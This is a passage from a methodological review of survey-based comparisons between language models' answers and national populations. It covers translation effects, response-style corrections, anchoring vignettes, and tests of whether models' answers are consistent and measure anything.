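| The role of the military | 3.1 (back-translation) | 3.4 (2001 questionnaire) |

The model's answer to the 2001 questionnaire is 2.1 points above its answer to the master. With *E* for the master, *T* for the new translation, *B* for the back-translation and *F* for the fieldwork questionnaire, this difference splits in two ways:

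$$F - E = (B - E) + (F - B) = (T - E) + (F - T)$$

| Contrast | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* − *E* | Effect of language on the intended question | +0.2 |
| *F* − *B* | Effect of language on the question that respondents received | +0.3 |
| *B* − *E* | Effect of the changed meaning, in English | +1.8 |
| *F* − *T* | Effect of the changed meaning, in Vietnamese | +1.9 |
| (*F* − *T*) − (*B* − *E*) | Whether the changed meaning matters more in one language | +0.1 |

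Here nearly all the difference comes from the translation error. Since 99% of Vietnamese respondents approved, their average was at least 2.98. A model that answers 1.3 to the English master questionnaire is at least 1.7 points away from that average, but at most 0.6 points away when it answers the Vietnamese questionnaire. The closer match is the right one for forecasting recorded answers, but it isn't evidence that the model and the Vietnamese respondents agree about military rule, because neither was answering that question.

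These estimates assume that each translation keeps its content, which is never quite true. The researcher therefore needs to measure the effect of translation itself, by translating *T* back into English and comparing the answer with the answer to *E*. If this round trip moves the answer by half a point, translation alone could explain a half-point difference between *B* and *E*. Two independent new translations are better than one, because a single translation may be faulty. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had the master, the official versions, new translations and rewordings, but no back-translation of the official versions and no human answers to compare with. For the 13 questions of Vicario and colleagues, five texts and ten answers to each would take 650 requests per language, which is a small addition to most studies.

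A language effect in this design is not necessarily an error. Vietnamese text may lead a model to answer as a Vietnamese person would, or the model may draw on different training text, and the four answers cannot distinguish these explanations. The design also measures the model's reaction to a wording, which may differ from people's reactions. A large difference between *B* and *E* is a reason to have native speakers check the question, but a small difference does not rule out a problem, because "most people" translated into another language and back is still "most people", however many people respondents take it to mean.

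To examine a regional gap, the researcher repeats the procedure for each country and computes the gap once with each of the four texts. A gap that appears only with the English master probably comes from the mismatch between texts. If the gap is about the same size with all four, neither the translation nor the prompt language explains it. The remaining possible explanations are the model's values, the range of people covered by phrases such as "most people", and how people use the answer scale.

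## Measuring and correcting habits of using the answer scale

Two people with the same opinion can choose different answers to a survey question because one tends to agree with any statement or prefers the ends of the scale. These response styles vary between countries, so they can make a model look closer to one population than to another. Researchers can measure and partly correct them, but the corrections may also remove real opinion.

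### The main habits and their indices

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) distinguish five habits in *Response styles in marketing research*: agreeing, disagreeing, choosing the endpoints, choosing the midpoint, and answering without regard to the question. A related problem is socially desirable answering, or giving the answer that makes a good impression. The table shows how researchers usually measure the most important of these.

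| Habit | Index | What else can raise the index |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Share of "agree" answers minus share of "disagree" answers, over unrelated or oppositely worded statements | Real support for many of the statements |
| Choosing endpoints | Share of answers at either end of the scale | Strong or confident opinions |
| Choosing the midpoint | Share of answers in the middle category | Indifference, or having no opinion |
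| Socially desirable answering | Number of improbable virtues that a person claims, such as never telling a lie | Unusually good behaviour |

The difficulty is to tell a habit from an opinion. Suppose that a person's habit of agreeing adds *s* points to every answer. With intercept τ, loading λ and construct score η, and leaving out random error, the answers to a statement and to its exact opposite are

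$$y^{+} = \tau + \lambda\eta + s, \qquad y^{-} = \tau - \lambda\eta + s$$

If the intercept is 3 and the loading is 0.8, someone who answers 3.8 to the first statement may have a construct score of 1 and no habit of agreeing, or a construct score of 0 and a habit that adds 0.8 points. More statements worded in the same direction would not distinguish these cases, but the opposite statement does, because someone with the higher construct score answers 2.2 to it and someone with the habit answers 3.8 again.

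Unrelated statements serve the same purpose. If someone agrees with thirty statements about food, politics, work and holidays, a single opinion is unlikely to be the reason. Endpoint answering can only be measured with unrelated statements, because a person with a strong opinion chooses one end of the scale for a statement and the other end for its opposite.

### How much countries differ

Baumgartner and Steenkamp found that response styles distorted scale scores in large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. The distortion depended on how many items had reversed wording and how far the average answer was from the midpoint. According to *Clusters of cultures*, van Herk and colleagues found a stronger habit of agreeing in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Such habits can therefore affect how Western countries rank on a model's agreement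 score, as well as the gap between the West and other regions.

Two larger comparisons looked for causes. In 2005, Timothy Johnson, Patrick Kulesa and colleagues studied 19 countries and found that people agreed less in individualist countries and chose endpoints more in countries that score high on Hofstede's power distance and masculinity. These links are weak evidence about causes because some of Hofstede's dimensions replicate poorly. Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 mail survey in 26 countries found that people chose the midpoint more often when they answered in English, and the endpoints more often in their own language. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), Harzing also reports that people who had learned more about differences between countries chose more endpoints on questions about behaviour, probably because they were more confident. So what looks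 like a national habit may partly reflect how much people know about the topic.

Broad cultural labels do not predict these habits reliably. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports growing support for a link between collectivism and agreeing, endpoint and midpoint answering. Because collectivism predicts more answers both at the ends of the scale and in the middle, it is of little use for correcting a particular country's data. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites evidence that socially desirable answering is also stronger in collectivist cultures. *Response Styles and how to Correct them* describes differences in all these scale habits between paper, telephone and online versions of the same questionnaire, so surveys that mix these methods can create differences between countries.

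*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the differences can be. In the study, 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings, scoring short pieces of music from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptors, such as sweet, sad and cold.

| | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
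| Share of ratings at 1 or 5 | 26% | 48% | 47% |

Spanio and colleagues use the average rating to measure the tendency to agree. Since the descriptors include opposites such as hot and cold, a high average is more likely to reflect a habit of agreeing than it would on a scale of similar items. But the two rows are not independent evidence. Ratings in Argentina and Italy averaged about 2, so most of the endpoint ratings there must have been 1s, and using fewer 1s would both raise the average and lower the share of endpoint ratings. The samples also differed in age, averaging 27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina.

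### How endpoint answering changes a person-by-person score

Some studies compare a model with each respondent and then average the results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses the score

$$A_{pmq} = 1 - \frac{|a_{pq} - a_{mq}|}{R_q}$$

where $a_{pq}$ is person *p*'s answer to question *q*, $a_{mq}$ is the model's answer, and $R_q$ is the number of answer categories. In one invented country, half the people answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. In another, half answer 1 and half answer 5. Both countries have a mean of 3, so a model that answers 3 matches both means perfectly. But it is one point from everyone in the first country and two points from everyone in the second, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

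| Model's answer | Country with 2s and 4s | Country with 1s and 5s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The difference of 0.2 is entirely a measurement effect if people in the second country hold the same opinions and only express them more strongly, but it reflects a real difference in opinion if they are more divided. We cannot tell which is true from the answers to this question alone. The difference disappears for a model that answers 5, because no respondent can answer higher, so only the mean matters. A habit of choosing endpoints therefore distorts comparisons most when the model gives moderate answers.

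The effect in the example is large compared with published gaps. In the European Social Survey study, average scores over 45 questions differed by 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest- and lowest-scoring countries. On a five-point scale, that is 0.45 points per answer, less than half the difference in the example. Real countries differ less in their answering habits than the two in the example. The study also included a check on extreme answering.

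A habit of choosing the ends of the scale matters less when a population's answers are far from the model's. About 90% of Jordanian respondents chose 1 on the ten-point question about homosexuality. If all of them would have chosen 3 without this habit, Jordan's mean would rise from 1.3 to about 3.1, still almost seven points below GPT-4o's answer of 10.

### Centring and standardising each person's answers

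The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average over all items from each of their answers. If person *i* has a habit that adds $s_i$ points to every answer, the centred answer is

$$y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i = (\tau_j - \bar\tau) + (\lambda_j - \bar\lambda)\,\eta_i + (\varepsilon_{ij} - \bar\varepsilon_i)$$

where $\bar\tau$ and $\bar\lambda$ are averages over the items. The habit is gone. But if every item has the same loading, the construct is gone too, because $\lambda_j - \bar\lambda$ is zero. If half the items have a loading of 0.8 and the other half, with reversed wording, have −0.8, the average loading is zero and the construct survives in full.

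Centring is most useful when a questionnaire covers several values and the researcher wants to know how people rank them. Schwartz recommends it for his value portraits. For example, people might rate the importance of three things from 1 to 5.

| | Family | Money | Tradition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person in country A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Typical person in country B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
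| Model | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Before centring, the model matches B exactly and is one point from A on each item. After centring, all three rows become +1, −1 and 0, so the model matches both countries. This correction is right if A's higher ratings come from a habit of using the scale, but it removes a real difference if people in A care more about all three items.

The researcher also has to centre the model's answers. Comparing its raw answers of 4, 2 and 3 with the centred human answers would show a difference of three points on every item. Missing answers cause a less obvious error. If the model refuses to answer the question about family, its average over the other two is 2.5, and its centred answers are −0.5 and +0.5 instead of −1 and 0. They then differ from the centred answers of people with the same priorities. To avoid this, the researcher has to recalculate the respondents' averages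 over the same two items.

Centring also makes ordinary factor analysis unreliable. Each person's centred answers add up to zero, so a high answer on one item forces lower answers elsewhere. With *n* items of equal variance, the average correlation between items is exactly −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.5 for three items, regardless of respondents' opinions.

Standardising also divides each centred answer by the standard deviation of that respondent's answers. Someone who answers 2, 4, 2, 4 then gets the same scores as someone who answers 1, 5, 1, 5. This removes the effect of a habit of choosing the ends of the scale, but also any real difference in how strongly people feel. Standardising is impossible for a respondent who always gives the same answer, such as a model that always answers 3, because the standard deviation is zero.

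When Spanio and colleagues standardised their ratings, the country difference in average level fell from 6.9% of the variation not explained by other factors to less than 0.1%. Standardising gives every participant the same average, so this difference would have vanished even if Japanese listeners had really heard more of every quality in the music. The drop is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that much of the apparent difference between cultures comes from how people use the scale. The better evidence is that countries still differed in which descriptors they rated highly, by about as much as before (2.8% compared with 2.6%). In a comparison with a model, standardising can likewise show whether a difference in priorities is robust, but not whether a difference in level was real.

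### Balanced wording and style factors

A balanced questionnaire has as many statements for a position as against it. After the researcher reverses the scores for the statements against it, a habit of agreeing raises half the scores and lowers the other half, so it cancels out of the total. This correction could not work for the five gender questions that Lomazzi tested, because agreeing was the traditional answer to all of them.

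Researchers have to balance the wording of the statements before fieldwork, and a negative such as "it is not true that men make better leaders" can confuse respondents or be mistranslated. Balancing also doesn't correct for a habit of choosing the ends of the answer scale. Even with balanced wording, a habit of agreeing can disturb tests of invariance, because it makes the reversed statements correlate with one another and appear to measure a separate construct.

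Researchers can instead estimate the habit along with the construct, by adding a style factor *s* to the equation for an answer:

$$y_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\eta_i + s_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The style factor loads 1 on every item, however the item is worded, while the construct loads positively on some items and negatively on others. *Clusters of cultures* discusses modelling the habit of agreeing this way for questions about family and gender roles in Europe, and cites earlier work showing that the habit raises both intercepts and factor scores if researchers ignore it. The method assumes that the habit is equally strong on every item. Like the simple index, it needs opposite or unrelated items.

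The habit of choosing the ends of the scale needs a different model, because it moves high answers up and low answers down. *Using item response theory to measure extreme response style in marketing research* (De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues, 2008) presents a model in which some items can measure the habit better than others, and these differences can vary between groups. Another approach lets the thresholds between answer options move outwards or inwards by country.

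*Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) used such thresholds to reanalyse a survey of love in 45 countries. The original study had found that love experiences were most intense at intermediate levels of human development. The coefficient for this curve was −0.06 (95% interval −0.10 to −0.02) with fixed thresholds and −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01) after the correction. The pattern became weaker and uncertain, but this does not mean it was false. No correction is clearly the best, so Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how much the result depends on the choice.

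A style factor may also partly reflect personality. *Student assessment of teaching as a source of information* cites a study in which the tendencies to agree, to choose endpoints, to choose midpoints and to give socially desirable answers formed one general factor, which was strongly related to a general factor of personality. If people in one country answer more cautiously because they are more cautious, correcting for the habit removes part of a real cultural difference.

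### Judging oneself against the people nearby

When people answer a question such as "how independent are you?", they usually compare themselves with the people around them. A Japanese person may therefore feel independent while a Canadian with the same habits feels dependent, because each is judging by local standards. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect.

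In a simple version, people subtract a share *w* of their country's average construct score from their own before they answer. The country's mean is then

$$\bar{y}_{jc} = \tau_j + \lambda_j(1 - w)\,\bar\eta_c$$

If *w* is 0.5, the survey records only half of the real difference between countries but the full difference between people in the same country. The difference between countries shrinks by the same proportion on every item, so a test of scalar invariance does not detect the problem. Suppose two countries have equated means of 4 and 2 but recorded means of 3.5 and 2.5. A model that answers 4 without comparing itself to anyone is two points closer to the first country, but the data show it only one point closer. This distortion hides part of a Western tilt rather than creating one.

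Most theories describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but Heine and colleagues noted that only 42 of 76 published comparisons on rating scales pointed that way, while the other 34 pointed the opposite way. They showed a standard questionnaire on independence and interdependence to 14 academic specialists on Japan, none of them psychologists. For each of the 23 statements, most of the specialists expected the difference that the theories predict.

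They then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, and analysed the 16 statements the specialists had agreed on most clearly. Each person answered three times: with no stated comparison, compared with most Japanese, and compared with most North Americans. With no stated comparison, the expected pattern was weak and not statistically significant. It was strong when people compared themselves with the other culture, and reversed when they compared themselves with their own. The reversal makes sense because people who choose to live abroad are probably less typical of their own country.

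These answers could still reflect stereotypes about the other country, so Heine and colleagues compared groups within each country, using answers to the ordinary questionnaire from 1,280 people in Canada and 551 in Japan. Canadians of Asian descent were less independent and more interdependent than those of European descent, as expected. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese on both qualities. A habit of agreeing could explain that, but not why the difference between the two scores was about the same in each country, because the habit's effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

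*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with data from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. People in richer countries rated their social status higher, whereas average ratings would be unrelated to national wealth if people compared themselves only with compatriots. This rules out a *w* of 1 but not a smaller one, and Heine and colleagues had already written that comparison is only one way people judge themselves. Status questions with labels such as "upper class" may also offer a more widely shared standard than questions about independence. In the surveys used to judge models, the effect is therefore most plausible for Schwartz's portraits, which ask how much a described person is "like me", and least plausible for questions about acts such as signing a petition.

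### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette is a short description of an invented person. If everyone rates the same invented person, differences between their ratings reveal differences in how they use the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, turned this idea into a correction and tried it on political efficacy, the feeling of having a say in government:

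1. Respondents rate how much say they themselves have, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).
2. They read about five people who lack clean drinking water. Alison, at the top, supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to fix the problem. Moses, at the bottom, cannot vote and thinks that nobody in government cares.
3. They rate how much say each of these people has, on the same scale.
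4. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that respondent's own vignette ratings.

With *J* vignettes ordered from lowest to highest, people who rate themselves below the first vignette get a new score of 1, those level with it get 2, those between the first and the second get 3, and so on up to 2*J* + 1. An invented example with only Moses and Alison shows how this can reverse a comparison.

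| | Self-rating | Moses | Alison | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Respondent 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Respondent 1 reports more say, but feels less powerful than Moses. Respondent 2 feels more powerful than Moses.

King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states in 2002. The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a fictional person in the survey who could not vote. With controls for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans before the correction for differing standards and 0.36 below them after it. The Chinese respondents had used a lower standard, often choosing "little say" for a level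 of influence that Mexicans would call "no say".

The second version of the result comes from a statistical model in which the thresholds between answers depend on country, age, sex and education. It lets researchers give the vignettes to only some respondents, which saves interview time. It also makes use of ratings from people who rate two vignettes the same or put them in the wrong order, which is common. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, for instance, had to deal with such ratings when using three vignettes and a five-point scale.

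Mexicans plausibly do have more say, but nobody measured it directly. A second test had a better standard, because King and colleagues could compare people's ratings of their own eyesight with results from an eye chart. On the chart, the Chinese sample had considerably worse eyesight than the Slovak one. The self-ratings showed practically no difference (0.01 standard deviations), while the corrected ratings put the Chinese sample 0.46 standard deviations worse off. The correction therefore got the direction of the difference right, but the chart can't confirm its size because it uses a different scale.

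A model that described Mexicans as having more say than Chinese people would match the corrected answers but not the recorded ones.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The correction rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the answer scale for the vignettes in the same way as for themselves. It fails if, for example, people require more influence to say that they themselves have "a lot of say" than to say that Alison does. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the invented person's situation in the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues found that this assumption could fail when they considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only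 five.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. About 9,000 people rated vignettes on mobility, and a similar number rated vignettes on memory and learning. To test equivalence, they checked whether the perceived distance between two vignettes was the same for everyone, after allowing for different thresholds. To test consistency, they compared people's thresholds for the vignettes with thresholds estimated from walking speed, grip strength and memory tests. They had these measurements for only a few hundred people, at the sites in Ghana, South Africa and India.

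Both assumptions failed between countries, and Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not correct the comparison. Yet the mobility vignettes were in the right order by average rating at all eight sites. King and colleagues had used correct ordering as evidence for their method, but people can agree on the order of the vignettes and still disagree about the distances between them. Within single countries, equivalence held at most of the African sites and in India.

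The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. A detailed description helps everyone imagine the same person, but according to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, it can also make that person less like the respondent, who may then judge the person by a different standard than they use for themselves. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, partly because written vignettes take up a lot of interview time.

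There is no objective test for values, like an eye chart or walking test, that researchers could use to check response consistency. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues checked it for health by another method. People in an internet panel described and rated their own health, and in a later interview rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of themselves. If people use the same standard for themselves and others, the two sets of ratings should match. Researchers could adapt this design to values by using descriptions of religious practice or family life.

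Vignettes can also show in which countries people use an answer scale differently, without correcting anyone's answers. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool* uses them this way for the left-right scale in nine European countries. Detecting these differences requires vignette equivalence but not response consistency, so it needs fewer assumptions than correcting answers does. The standard World Values Survey questionnaire has no vignettes, so a study of models would need new interviews in each country. The model would also have to rate the vignettes, because its answer cannot be placed on the corrected scale without those ratings.

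## Checking that the model's own answers are a measurement

Better survey data make countries comparable, but a comparison with a model also depends on the model's answers. Researchers cannot check those answers with the usual tests of measurement invariance, because the tests need many respondents from each group and a model is only one respondent. They can still check whether a model's answer stays the same when they ask again, reword the prompt or reverse the scale.

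### One model is one respondent

Researchers estimate loadings from the way answers vary together. If errors are independent, the covariance between items *j* and *k* among the people of one country is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

A single model with a fixed construct score has no variance in η, so the covariance between items is zero whatever the loadings are, and the loadings cannot be estimated from it. The intercepts cannot be estimated either, because with ten items a researcher would have to estimate ten intercepts, ten loadings and a construct score from only ten answers. The researcher could score the model with intercepts and loadings estimated from human respondents, but this assumes the invariance that a test should establish.

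Some researchers create the missing variation artificially. The loadings they then estimate describe something different each time.

| What varies | Why answers differ | What a loading describes |
|---|---|---|
| People in a country | Upbringing, experience, circumstances | How answers depend on an attitude |
| Repeated draws from one model | Random choice of words | Which answers happen to change together |
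| Personas given to one model | Descriptions in the prompt | Which answers the model links with which kinds of people |
| Different models | Training | How answers differ between developers' products |

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and had to drop 18 items because the answer never changed. One of the remaining items asks whether the respondent is inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in the draws from GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. This shows that repeated draws don't behave like a population, but not that GPT-4 lacks a stable disposition. If a model's views were perfectly stable, only noise would vary between draws, so the model would fail the same test.

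Personas produce more variation in a model's answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a personality questionnaire as 100 invented people, each with a short description such as someone who loves to hike. In human samples, answers to this questionnaire separate cleanly into five traits, but none of the three models' answers did.

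Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They described 100 of these employees to each of 37 models, by age, education, job and similar facts, and had the model complete the same 68 items. To compare the loadings of the simulated and the real employees, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. For one factor it is

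$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_{jM}\lambda_{jH}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_{jM}^2\,\sum_j \lambda_{jH}^2}}$$

where *M* stands for the model and *H* for the humans. A value of 1 means that the two sets of loadings are proportional. High values can easily arise by chance. If all loadings on a single factor are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, for instance, shuffling them at random still gives a φ of about 0.97. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items 500 times for every model and questionnaire, and asked whether the real φ was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

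| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but the evidence for work performance is much stronger, because the seven models that did not pass on it had no usable factor solution. On attitudes to change, most models did no better than chance. Even a convincing φ concerns only the loadings, not the intercepts.

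The simulated employees also used the answer scales differently from the real ones. A simulated person's answers varied less across items, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for a real person. Although the prompt asked them to use the full range, the models chose the endpoints 22 percentage points less often on average and the midpoint 17 points more often. Their tendency to agree was only slightly stronger than in people, by about a quarter of a human standard deviation, but it ranged from clearly weaker in one model to much stronger in another. Persona panels can therefore help forecast the direction of a difference between groups, but a test of invariance between such a panel and a country's respondents compares people with a model's descriptions of people.

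### Noise in positions on the cultural map

A single respondent can still answer consistently or inconsistently. In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how consistently twelve models answered on the ten measures of the cultural map. Three of the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other nine were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and included four Chinese models and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic.

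They asked every question in English with 30 different introductions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one neutral introduction ten times with different random seeds. For model *m* and question *q*, the noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

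The first term is the standard deviation of the answers over the ten repetitions, and the second is the standard deviation over the 30 introductions. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If the ratio is above 1, a single model's answers vary more than the models' average answers differ from one another.

Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 had enough answers to compute a ratio. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14. The median was 0.87, and the highest value, 5.56, was for AceGPT's answers on abortion. Model size was a poor predictor of the ratio. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B never did.

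The formula is strict because it adds two standard deviations, when those of independent noise sources should be combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. Recalculating the ratios that way from the published figures leaves about a third of the combinations above 1. The formula also counts some of GPT-4o's noise twice, since its answers to the 30 introductions already included random sampling. It undercounts the noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the repetitions ran without random variation.

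Tone alone moved some models a long way on the map. Mistral-7B shifted by up to 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. The shifts were partly systematic, since on average both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher's choice of tone can therefore strengthen or weaken a Western tilt.

In Tao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o was 3.90 units closer to Finland than to Jordan. A shift of 2.41 units, as large as Mistral's, could reverse that order, but a shift of less than 1.95 units in any direction could not. This comparison is rough because Nguyen and Ahmad computed their axes from the averages of 88 countries, while Tao and colleagues used individual answers, so a unit may not have the same length on both maps.

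Two models can't be placed on the map because it needs all ten measures. Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion with any of the 30 introductions, and AceGPT gave none on national pride. A model that mostly refuses can also look perfectly consistent. AceGPT rated the importance of God with only four of the 30 introductions, but it gave the same number each time, so its prompt noise on that question is zero.

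The remaining ten models all landed in the self-expression half of the map, which replicates the Western cluster in models from the United States, Europe and China. But the cluster is loose, with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B about seven units apart, mostly on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values.

### What the spread between models can and cannot tell

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not the distance between countries. When the ratio is high, one cannot tell a model from other models on that question, but it may still be very clear which country the model is closer to.

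Suppose twelve models all gave average answers of 9 or 10 on homosexuality. Their spread would be at most about half a point, so a model whose answers varied by 0.6 points would fail, even though all its answers would be far closer to Sweden's mean than to Jordan's 1.3. A model can also pass when its answers are too noisy for the comparison. If models differ by two points and one of them has a noise of half a point, its ratio of noise to spread is only 0.25, but the noise is too large to tell whether the model is closer to a country with a mean of 6.0 or one with a mean of 6.3.

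For a regional gap, the relevant noise is the noise in the gap itself. Take two countries with means *A* and *B*, where *A* is higher, and a model that answers *m*. The model is closer to the first country by

$$|m - B| - |m - A| = \begin{cases} A - B & \text{if } m \ge A \\ 2m - A - B & \text{if } B < m < A \\ B - A & \text{if } m \le B \end{cases}$$

The same amount of noise in a model's answers can change the result on one question and have no effect on another. If two countries have means of 8 and 2, answers of 8, 9 and 10 are all 6 points closer to the first mean than to the second, so noise in that range doesn't change the gap between the two distances. Between the means, each point of noise changes that gap by two points, and an answer that varies between 4 and 6 changes which country is closer.

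Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's culture. This would remove a median of four questions per model, and different ones for different models, so the models would no longer be comparable. It would also remove questions on which all models agree, which may show a shared tilt most clearly. Nguyen and Ahmad are right that passing the test would only establish consistency, since consistent answers can still fail to express anything that resembles a human value.

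Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the instability of models with differences between countries. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. National averages had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of a point on a four-point scale. For five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The shifts were often larger than 0.114. Shifts of that size can change which of several similar countries a model is closest to, but may not move it from one end of the range of countries to the other.

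Reversing the answer options also had large effects on the cultural map's ten questions. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, told models to answer as a person from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. Answering as a Bangladeshi, GPT-4o matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the options in their original order, and on four with the order reversed. Mistral Large 2's matches rose from two to four.

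The available response options also affect a model's answers. An earlier study found that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality when it has to choose between saving people from two countries. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time it was available, and its choices showed a ranking of nationalities only when it was not. A survey question without a middle category can likewise make indifference look like an opinion.

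They also tested whether prompts could make models answer like people from a particular country. Even with a prompt optimised for this, models were on average 1.94 times as far from the countries as the countries were from one another. Part of this gap may be arithmetical, because a country's position summarises many people's answers, which keeps it away from the ends of most scales, whereas a single respondent can move from one end to the other.

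### Opinion or a preference for one end of the scale

A model can be perfectly consistent without answering the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested this in June 2026 with 56 models, 46 with downloadable weights and ten commercial ones. They tested personality and attitudes to risk, not national values.

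Their equation separates a trait from a directional bias, meaning a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of content:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale. The trait is $\theta_i$ and the bias is $b_i$. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for forward items, on which a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for reversed ones. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. A respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item are then expected to be

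$$\bar{R}_{f,i} = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \bar{R}_{r,i} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

When a model answers opposite statements, as when people do, only the bias moves both averages in the same direction. The trait score is the midpoint of the scale plus half the difference between the averages, and the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint. If one model answers 4 to both statements on a five-point scale and another answers 2 to both, both models have a trait score of 3, but their biases are +1 and −1.

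Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias. With ρ for this correlation, the share of the variation due to bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to a 300-item questionnaire that measures five personality traits, each with nearly as many reversed items as forward ones. They asked the models each item in a new conversation, without a persona. Among 20,993 people, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the 56 models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Bias thus accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

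Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlation stayed positive for all five traits when these models were excluded. Among the models with downloadable weights, larger ones were not significantly less biased. The commercial models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

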